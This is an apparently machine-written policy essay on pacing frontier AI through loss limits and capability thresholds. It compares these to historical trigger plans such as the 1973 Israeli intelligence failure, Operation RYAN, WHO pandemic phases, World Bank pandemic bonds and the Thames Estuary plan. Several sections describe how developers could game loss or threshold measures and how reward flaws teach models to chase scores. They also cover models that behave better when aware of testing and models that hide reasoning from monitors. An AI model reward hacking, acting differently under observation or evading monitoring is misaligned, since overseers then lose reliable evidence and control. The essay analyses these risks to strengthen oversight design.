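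OpenAI's pretraining loss may soon reach 0.700. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased model from November had already reached 0.732. At the faster rate, the remaining 0.032 would take about two and a half months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

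Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit, one of which is that it doesn't reflect later training. The table gives his figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with capability measured on Anthropic's in-house index of many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different data, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
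|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but high loss does not show that it is weak. Similarly, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on particular tasks followed loss predictably in only 39 per cent of the cases examined.

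Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate loss. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of its training data diverge from that of the test data. Each change could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers never see pretraining loss, so they would not punish the company. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse model or lying about it.

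*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but it is harder to judge a company that starts predicting several tokens at once or changes how it divides text into tokens, because the company might have good reasons for doing either.

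Token counts can distort comparisons even between honest companies. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage with a total loss of 120, but one company's software divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 200. The losses per token are then 0.92 and 0.60. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any shared limit. Dividing by characters instead would remove most of the problem, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments were not hard. Manheim, who helped devise the four forms of Goodhart's law, considers loss harder to game than most alternatives unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

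Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of one can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

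Kaplan accepts that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison varied the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not directly show that more reinforcement learning makes models worse. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because OpenAI has found that as loss falls, they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

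The objection about later training seems the most damaging, because it holds even if every company is honest. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a larger regime, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They also warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms under the limit, and could catch up very quickly once it was relaxed or broken.

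### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The announcement that a model has crossed a threshold usually has to come from the company that would bear the cost. Williams and Freund list this problem among Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 of its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

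A developer can act on this incentive without lying. Suppose it has five defensible ways to analyse its data, each with an even chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 97 per cent. Real analyses overlap, which lowers that figure but still leaves the developer a lot of choice. Reasonable analyses of the acceleration at Anthropic gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, on either side of the threshold of 2.

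Version 3.0 weakened the incentive by making a crossing less burdensome for the company, but a declaration now has less effect. Anthropic may also have a reason to declare early, since investors are likely to welcome evidence of fast progress. Its two November 2026 statements about the automated-research threshold show how the same definition can support a cautious message to the public and an ambitious one to investors.

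### How Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a lower and a higher threshold for automated research. It replaced them with a single threshold, which it later redefined.

| Period | What counted as crossing | What Anthropic would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026, lower threshold | A model could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked entirely remotely | Make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
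| Before February 2026, upper threshold | A model could dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling" | Apply safeguards beyond those for the lower threshold |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue the goals in its roadmap and publish risk reports with outside review |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | A model could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress had doubled with automation as a plausible cause | Follow a similar plan, with outside review only if the report has important redactions |

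The new threshold in version 3.0 was close to the old upper one, because Anthropic had already interpreted "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress in one. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and the duty to make an affirmative case. It instead recommended that every developer at the threshold make a "strong argument" for safety, but did not commit itself to making one. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

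Anthropic also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, but Anthropic later compared current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The fastest rate in a period is at least as high as that period's average, so the change may have made a doubling harder to reach.

### Telling a correction from a moved line

A developer that finds a threshold badly designed should change it. Outsiders cannot read its motives, but they can ask five questions about the change:

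- Did the developer make the change before its models came close to the line?
- Do its reasons concern the danger itself, or only the difficulty of complying?
- Does the new definition still cover the harm that the old one stood for?
- Did the duties attached to the threshold stay as strict?
- Does the developer also publish its latest results under the old definition?

Anthropic's downgrading of its self-copying trigger in 2024 looks like a correction, because its reason concerned the danger itself.

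Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite improved the definition but weakened the response it had promised. The new definition covered the dramatic speed-up that, as METR later pointed out, the old one could miss. That improvement did not require weaker duties, which Anthropic justified separately on the grounds that it could not reduce the industry's risk alone. The timing was also poor, since Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" near the lower threshold that same month.

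The July change to the definition, which excluded AI that merely keeps overall progress steady, is harder to defend. Steady progress is less alarming than a doubling, but AI that does most of the research can still escape human oversight. The change came about a month before Anthropic estimated that its research was moving almost twice as fast.

When every change to a policy loosens it, that is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because developers set many early tripwires cautiously and honest corrections may mostly loosen them. If four in five honest corrections loosen a policy, five in a row will do so about a third of the time, compared with 3 per cent if loosening and tightening were equally likely.

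### Gaming a probability

Updating can be manipulated at more points, and each manipulation is harder to see. An official who does not want to act can start with a lower prior. In the earlier example, two passed tests multiplied the odds of danger by six and raised the estimate from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. With a prior of 3 per cent, the same results give 16 per cent, below the adviser's threshold of 20 per cent.

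Selecting the evidence is even more effective. Suppose a developer runs six independent tests, three that double the odds of danger and three that halve them. Together, the six results leave an estimate of 10 per cent unchanged. If the developer publishes only the three reassuring results, readers who take them at face value will lower their estimate to 1.4 per cent.

The choice of benchmarks can similarly affect composite measures. Anthropic's capability index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that different reasonable sets of benchmarks can emphasise a model's strengths or play them down. According to related notes titled *Epoch AI*, most of the hundreds of benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal. Outsiders can't easily check whether another selection would have changed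 the result.

A panel's membership can determine its estimate. In the 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the groups' medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent respectively. If five sceptics and four worried members sit on a panel, each holding their group's median view, the panel's median is 0.12 per cent. Replacing one sceptic with a worried member raises it to 20 per cent. The average rises only from 9 to 11 per cent, but one extreme estimate can shift an average a long way. An organiser should therefore choose the members and decide how to combine their forecasts before anyone submits one.

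Unlike a tripwire, an honest adviser can trust a measure less once developers have a reason to game it. Suppose that before a limit on loss exists, 90 per cent of harmless models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones fall on what will be the permitted side. If the adviser had put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 per cent, finding it on that side should lower the estimate to about 8 per cent. If developers respond to the limit by keeping 80 per cent of dangerous models on the permitted side, the same finding should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent, though a tripwire would treat the two findings alike.

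### Remedies

Using several measures makes gaming harder. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also track how much of the development of new models AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Suppose crossing any one of four thresholds triggers action, and a developer has an even chance of keeping a dangerous model below each. If the measures are independent, the model escapes all four only about 6 per cent of the time. But a trick that suppresses a model's performance generally would defeat several measures at once, and acting on any one of four thresholds also causes more false triggers than relying on a single one.

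Undisclosed tests stop a developer from preparing a model for particular questions. They do little against a developer that raises loss on all text, and outsiders cannot judge whether a secret test is fair. Small secret tests are also noisy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen data for its loss measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for every company, which would also remove the developer's control over the questions.

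Outside evaluators with enough access can deal with the tricks that a secret test misses. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model further to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. That would expose crude manipulation, but someone would still have to rule on doubtful cases, and Pachocki's proposal includes no adjudicator. Anthropic has argued that wider outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

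None of these measures prevents a company from rewriting the threshold itself. Advance notice would help and requires no new science. A developer could tighten a definition immediately but would have to announce a loosening, say, three months before it took effect. In the meantime, it would report its results under both definitions so that everyone could see whether the change altered the verdict. However, a faulty threshold would stay in force for those three months, during which a capability that doubles every four months would grow by about 70 per cent. If the threshold is too cautious, the developer would bear most of the burden, through unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release.

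## Trigger plans in intelligence, epidemics and flood defence

Intelligence agencies, health authorities and flood engineers used tripwires long before AI developers did. Official inquiries, archives and published plans from five cases show what people watched for, what they planned to do and what happened. We can also ask whether someone who kept revising a probability would have done better in each case, though hindsight makes that easier to answer.

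### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 and took its army by surprise. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed this largely on a theory known as "the conception". Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would attack only alongside Egypt. Analysts therefore used Egypt's air power as their indicator and considered war very unlikely as long as Egypt lacked this capability.

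The planned response was to mobilise the reserves. The director of military intelligence had assured the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance, but the army relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts.

Many warnings arrived in the days before the 1973 war, and the Egyptian and Syrian forces along the front lines were larger than ever before. Analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones, and the Syrian build-up as defensive. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports declassified testimony that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. On 5 October the official assessment was still "low probability", or even "lower than low".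 At about 4.30 a.m. the next day, the director warned that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., so the army had less than ten hours to prepare.

According to a source's report in the Israel State Archives, the Egyptians were also surprised that Israel was not responding to their preparations. They thought the Israelis were either confidently waiting to destroy the Egyptian army or unaware of how serious the situation was.

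The analysts had treated the absence of a milestone as proof of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had been 90 per cent sure that Egypt would wait for more air power, and had put the chance of an attack that month at 20 per cent if they were wrong. Their overall estimate of an attack would have started at 2 per cent. A build-up five times as likely before an attack as before an exercise would have raised it to 9 per cent, and an independent warning four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise would have raised it to 29 per cent. If mobilising would prevent 20 times as much harm as it caused, the army should have acted once the estimate reached 5 per cent, which would have happened after the first sign. An analyst who was certain that Egypt would wait would have started at zero, and no evidence could have raised that estimate.

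The commission reasoned similarly. It held that the chief of staff should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the analysts, arguing that intelligence agencies must choose between working assumptions and that some will be wrong. Earlier exercises had also ended peacefully, which made the new build-up a weaker sign of war. But even if both ratios had been only 2, the estimate would have reached about 8 per cent, still above the threshold. The head of research told the commission that he had been willing to re-examine the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his department's assessments had never departed from it.

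### Operation RYAN

Israeli analysts relied too heavily on one indicator, whereas the Soviet Union collected almost 300 indicators. In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that they had to help prevent a Western nuclear first strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published a record of the speech, notes there was no evidence that NATO intended one. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

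East German files provide most of the detail. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer show in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the catalogue of warning signs grew to 292, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers watched the White House parking lot and checked how much blood was in blood banks. Some signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

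The planned response is less clear. According to KGB cables, Soviet nuclear forces needed timely warning to take "retaliatory measures", but Fischer suspects the real purpose was to strike first. The KGB and its East German partner apparently never ranked or weighted the signs, and it is not clear from the files how many would have been enough to predict an attack.

KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, called this a "vicious circle".

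In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise and the larger manoeuvres around it matched several signs in the catalogue. The United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, participants put on protective suits, and NATO used a new format for nuclear orders. Gordievsky recalled telegrams from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases that had not happened. They implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

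Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Some consider it the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. Colom Piella (2024) reviews the East German files in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* and concludes that the usual account, in which RYAN played a central part in the crisis, is probably wrong. Other records from the time also suggest less panic. In May 1983 the Soviet foreign minister told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and East Germany did not begin collecting signs in earnest until 1985. RYAN reports were still arriving in April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

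Someone updating the probability of an attack would first have asked how often each sign appears in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear in a typical month with no attack planned. The same person would also have noticed that a single exercise can produce many signs at once. Five independent signs, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times, multiply the odds of an attack by 32. If one exercise explains all five, together they may raise the odds little more than a single sign would.

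The reporting rule also made the reports less informative. When officers must pass on alarming news whether or not they believe it, alarming reports are almost as likely in peacetime as before an attack, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. But probability updating would not have helped leaders who took the reports at face value.

The KGB also treated reassuring evidence as a warning. Its well-placed agents at NATO headquarters learned in detail how the alliance planned to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to defend itself. The KGB decided that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare its own attack. Consistent updating requires that if some discoveries would raise the estimated probability of an attack, others would lower it.

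Some of those running the programme saw the danger. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin told Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, that the signs needed to be revised and made more precise. Wolf wanted constant assessments of whether events amounted to a crisis. This is close to what someone who favours probability updating would have recommended.

### The pandemic phases of 2009

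The World Health Organization (WHO) had a much shorter list. It divided the approach of an influenza pandemic into numbered phases, of which Phase 6 was a full pandemic. The indicator was how far a new virus had spread, not how ill it made people. The phases were meant to guide countries in carrying out their pandemic plans, which 74 per cent of countries had by 2009. Some governments had also signed advance contracts for vaccine that would take effect at Phase 6.

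Planners had mostly been thinking of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. If it had begun spreading easily, nobody would have needed a separate measure of severity. The H1N1 virus that appeared in the spring of 2009 reached several countries within days, but the vast majority of people infected did not need hospital treatment. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April, according to its *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, and moved to Phase 6 on 11 June.

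Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suggested that it had rushed to Phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review its response. Their report, published in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence of commercial influence. WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions.

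But WHO had given its critics evidence to cite. One of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition concerned only spread. WHO then changed some of its pages to match the definition, without notice or explanation, which looked like an attempt to change the definition itself.

The committee also thought the phases needlessly complex, since there were more phases than different responses. It suggested that three might be enough: baseline, alert and pandemic. It asked WHO to measure severity separately in every influenza epidemic, using several indicators such as deaths, hospital admissions and pressure on health services, and to publish the uncertainty in each estimate. It did not want severity added to the definition of a pandemic.

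Someone updating a probability would have estimated spread and severity separately from the start, but would still have had trouble estimating severity. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died. That is about 24 deaths, or 2.7 per cent of the hospital patients. If only one infected person in 100 went to hospital, about 0.03 per cent of everyone infected died, but nobody yet knew how many people had been infected. In August, advisers to the US president set out a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range turned out to be about five times the actual number of deaths.

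Governments had to order vaccine while severity was still very uncertain. An updater would probably have ordered it too, but could have scaled back the response later, as new evidence lowered the severity estimates, if the contracts allowed it. Phase 6 gave no signal to scale back, because the virus was still spreading.

The virus still did harm. In the United States, 87 per cent of those who died were under 65, and working-age adults faced 12 times the risk of death they face in ordinary influenza seasons. A single scale from mild to severe would have hidden this difference between age groups, so anyone updating probabilities would have needed separate estimates for each group.

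WHO now distinguishes between levels of emergency and risk. In May 2026 it declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with two confirmed cases in Uganda, but decided that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", a stricter category in the current rules. WHO's *Temporary recommendations* (2026) rated the risk as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and its neighbours, and low for the rest of the world, and gave each group different advice.

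### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Unlike WHO's phases, the World Bank's pandemic insurance left almost no room for judgement. After donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the bank set up a fund to send money quickly to the poorest countries. Part of the money came from bonds and similar contracts sold to private investors, who would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions.

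World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six conditions for COVID-19:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there had been at least 250 cases
- at least 250 people had died in the countries that counted towards the trigger
- more than one country had had at least 20 deaths
- more than 20 per cent of the cases were confirmed
- cases in those countries were growing exponentially

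The planned response was a grant of up to $195.84 million for a coronavirus, out of total insurance cover of $425 million.

The bonds' first serious test was the Ebola outbreak that began in the Congo in 2018. The conditions for an Ebola payout included more than 250 confirmed deaths and spread to a second country. Artemis, a publication on this type of insurance, calculated that meeting them would at first have released $28.5 million. GlobalCapital later put the death toll at 2,169, but the bonds did not pay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, explains that a payout required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and Uganda had recorded only a few. It adds that Uganda may have had unrecorded deaths.

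In a 2017 speech quoted in *Global health futures?*, the World Bank's president had raised very different expectations, saying that when Ebola struck, money would go out "with the first case".

When COVID-19 arrived, the growth condition caused the delay. On 9 April 2020, the independent company that checked the conditions ruled that cases in the eligible countries were not yet growing exponentially. Gulf Times reported that the disease had by then killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. The company confirmed about a week later that every condition had been met, 11 weeks after WHO had declared an international emergency.

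Critics called the payment "too little, too late". It came late in the global pandemic, but less so for the recipients, since the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases by then, or 0.62 per cent of the total. The money did not reach all 64 recipients until 30 September, so an earlier trigger would have removed only part of the delay.

If a serious outbreak had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of meeting all six. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, also criticise the growth condition because outsiders could not easily obtain the data and methods to check it. They suggest the condition may have been meant to show investors that an outbreak was still getting worse and the money was still needed. They do not see the insurance's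 failure to pay for an outbreak almost entirely within the Congo as a miscalculation in the trigger, because the insurance was for epidemics in several countries.

A funder that updated its estimate of the danger as evidence arrived would have released money for the Congo long before the two-thousandth death, because deaths in Uganda had little bearing on whether the Congo needed help. But investors would have been unlikely to sell insurance that paid out whenever the World Bank's own estimate passed some level, since the bank could have chosen the estimate. Using private money therefore required fixed conditions. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the cover.

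The fund also had a smaller pool of cash that its steering body could spend without waiting for those conditions. This "cash window" provided $50 million for the Congo outbreak in 2019. The Center for Global Development suggests that the World Bank could also avoid the delay of a slow trigger by paying as soon as the conditions look certain to be met, then recovering the money from the bonds. If the bank had advanced the full $195.84 million when the chance of a payout was 80 per cent, its expected loss would have been about $39 million. The bank did not renew the insurance after July 2020, and the fund closed the following April.

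### Signposts, adaptive pathways and the Thames Estuary

The bonds' conditions stayed the same for three years, while outbreaks took forms the bonds' designers had not planned for. Two planning methods are meant to avoid this problem by making revision part of the plan.

The research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan depends and identify those that might plausibly fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each, they choose signposts, events that would show that the assumption is weakening. They also take shaping actions, to make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, to prepare in case it does not. Israel's plan in 1973 depended on the assumption that intelligence would give enough warning. A hedge would have been a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone,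 but the commission found that the army had none.

The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed adaptive pathways for problems such as rising seas. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, such as the sea level at which a flood wall becomes too low. They then map which measures could take over at that point and which would no longer be possible. The map looks like a railway network, with several routes and transfer points between them. Planners watch signposts to see when a change of measure is approaching.

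The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, applies this approach to London. The flood defences, which include the Thames Barrier, protect 1.42 million people. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* lists the indicators it reviews every five years, including the number of people and buildings at risk, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea level rise. The agency updates the whole plan every ten years.

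The planned responses are to raise the defences along the river and eventually to upgrade or replace the barrier. Large works take decades, so the agency has to make the decision well before it needs the result. Suppose the barrier would become inadequate at a certain sea level. The level at which to decide is then:

decision level = inadequate level − rate of rise × lead time

If the sea rose by 8 millimetres a year and the project took 30 years, the agency would have to decide while the sea was still 24 centimetres below the level at which the defences would be inadequate. At 12 millimetres a year, the margin would be 36 centimetres.

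The first full update to the Thames Estuary 2100 plan came out in 2023 and changed two of the main dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
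| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The last two rows show that the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 between choosing an option and having it in place. The deadline for finishing did not move, so faster sea level rise cannot fully explain the earlier decision date.

Official accounts of the change upstream differ. In a press release, the Environment Agency cites accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea has been rising at the rates the original plan anticipated, and points instead to how often the barrier has to close. The two accounts are compatible if the plan had already allowed for some acceleration. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, engineers cannot maintain the barrier properly if it closes too often, and it may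 become less reliable. Someone watching only the sea level could have missed this problem. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open during more high tides.

Updating would have changed little here, because the scheduled reviews are already a form of updating. An adviser who revised the estimate every month might have changed the upstream deadline a few years sooner, but the work was still decades away. The main difference is that the agency can act without first agreeing on a probability for each rate of sea-level rise. It has kept all seven long-term options open and can choose between them when it knows more. It will need those probabilities in 2040, when it has to commit to one option.

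The Thames plan has worked so far, but no indicator has yet reached a level that forced anyone to pay for a new barrier, which would be the plan's hardest test. It is easier for officials to bring forward a deadline that their successors will have to meet.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The Thames method of working backwards from a deadline applies directly to AI, where lead time also determines a tripwire's buffer. Signposts apply to AI too. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI assumed that its unmonitored model was less capable than it was. Under assumption-based planning, the company would have had to name that assumption, decide which results would cast doubt on it, and have a hedge ready, such as monitoring the model anyway.

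But sea level is an unusually good indicator. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes the new sea level records for the estuary as among the longest in the UK. AI tests are harder to interpret, and many are already saturated.

The sea also rises slowly enough for the Thames plan to need a review only every five years. A capability that doubles every four months would double 15 times in that time, growing more than 30,000-fold. An AI developer that copied the plan would need reviews every few weeks, and could not expect to learn much about a model's effects on the world between them.

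AI developers and some models can react to a trigger plan by gaming its definitions and tests, whereas the sea does not react to a flood plan. AI is closer to the Israeli case, where Egypt disguised its war preparations as an exercise because it knew that Israel was watching. Epidemics fall in between, because the virus does not react to being monitored but a government can conceal cases. Madhav and colleagues note that South Africa suffered after it was the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which gives other governments a reason to keep quiet. AI developers have a similar reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. RYAN shows that people can also be under pressure to report warning signs, so anyone reading a report about an AI model should ask what the people who wrote it stood to gain or lose from each possible result.

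These five cases cannot show how often tripwires fail, because people remember and investigate failures more than successes. Israel set up the Agranat Commission because of a disaster, and no government would have held an inquiry into a timely mobilisation that deterred an attack. Suppose 100 organisations adopt trigger plans and ten plans fail. If historians write about five of the failures and three of the successes, their readers will see a failure rate of 63 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

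The same bias affects the comparison with updating. We can easily imagine an adviser who would have weighed the warnings correctly in October 1973, because we now know which ones were right. A fair test would also include all the weeks in which similar warnings proved false, and would require the adviser to write down the likelihood ratios before learning which weeks those were.

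## Designs that combine fixed triggers with judgement

A policy can use a fixed trigger to force a decision but leave the decision to people. It can also let people estimate the danger but fix in advance what happens if their estimate gets too high. Other designs link a series of triggers to a series of responses, or impose a restriction that expires unless somebody renews it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project proposed plans in autumn 2026 that draw on several of these ideas.

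### Triggers that start a review

The mildest combination is a tripwire that requires a developer to hold a review but leaves the outcome open. Anthropic's self-copying trigger became a tripwire of this kind in October 2024.

Reviewing each alarm before acting can reduce the cost of false triggers. The developer in the earlier example releases 20 models, one of them dangerous, and acts when either of two tests fires. That rule flags 4.6 models on average and misses 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. If each alarm instead started a review that cost 0.1 units and was right nine times in ten, the reviewers would order safeguards, at 1 unit each, for about 1.3 models instead of 4.6.

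Whether the review helps depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model does. If it does 5 units of harm, the review cuts the total loss from 4.7 units to 2.3. If it does 50 units, the review raises the loss from 5.1 units to 7.2, because the reviewers wrongly clear a tenth of the dangerous models that the tests had caught. For catastrophic harms, reviewers therefore need a stricter standard than "probably safe". In the 50-unit example, they should clear a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 2 per cent. A review can easily end up using a weaker standard. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, asked only whether a danger was more likely than not.

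### A panel's estimate as the trigger

In the second design, the action is fixed and the trigger is a probability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it. The paper's example is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month.

This reduces the problem of a precise tripwire no longer matching the danger it was meant to detect, since the assessors can use any evidence. It also rewards companies for lowering the risk in ways that no list of capabilities would mention. Lifland and colleagues give the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are a tenth as efficient but safer.

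A monthly limit allows more risk than it appears to, because a company that used its full allowance every month would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The choice of assessors also matters greatly, since replacing one member can substantially change a panel's median. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if governments carry it out well, but concede that it needs more preparation than simpler rules and gives a malicious or incompetent government more scope to do harm.

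### Graded responses and expiry dates

A ladder of responses starts with light measures, such as extra monitoring, and adds more burdensome ones as the evidence gets stronger. A false trigger on a low rung does little damage, and the developer has less reason to deny each crossing. If a single threshold imposes a burden of 10 units, a developer avoids all 10 by arguing that its model falls just short. If four thresholds each add 2.5 units, it avoids only 2.5 with each argument, though it has four definitions to dispute. A ladder also depends on capabilities rising one rung at a time, and a sudden jump could carry a model past several rungs before anyone has prepared the upper responses.

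An intermediate response might resemble the version of pacing that the think tank IFP proposes. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to useful applications or safety work. IFP expects AI to keep improving under this proposal, possibly much faster than today.

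Giving a restriction an expiry date makes up for a tripwire that has no reset rule. The WHO's temporary recommendations in a health emergency, for example, expire after three months unless the WHO extends them. But an expiry date can end a restriction that is still necessary. If each quarterly renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, the restriction has only a 66 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. The opposite default, keeping a restriction until somebody shows that it is safe to lift, protects better against catastrophe but lets a mistaken restriction last indefinitely.

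### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei outlined a US law on frontier AI in November 2026. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He accepts that companies have done this in minor ways for years, but he wants to prevent the extreme version, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

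Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a mechanism that would apply whenever a company trained a model with significantly greater capabilities. Nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and no one would have to prove that it was dangerous for this wait to begin. The restriction would expire by default, but a qualified agency could extend it substantially, and judgement would be needed mainly in deciding whether to do so.

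A wait measured in days also holds researchers back more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, researchers who must use a 60-day-old model have about 71 per cent of the newest model's capability, compared with about half if it doubles every two months.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. After training a new frontier model, it will wait that long before using the model in research on making later models more capable. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

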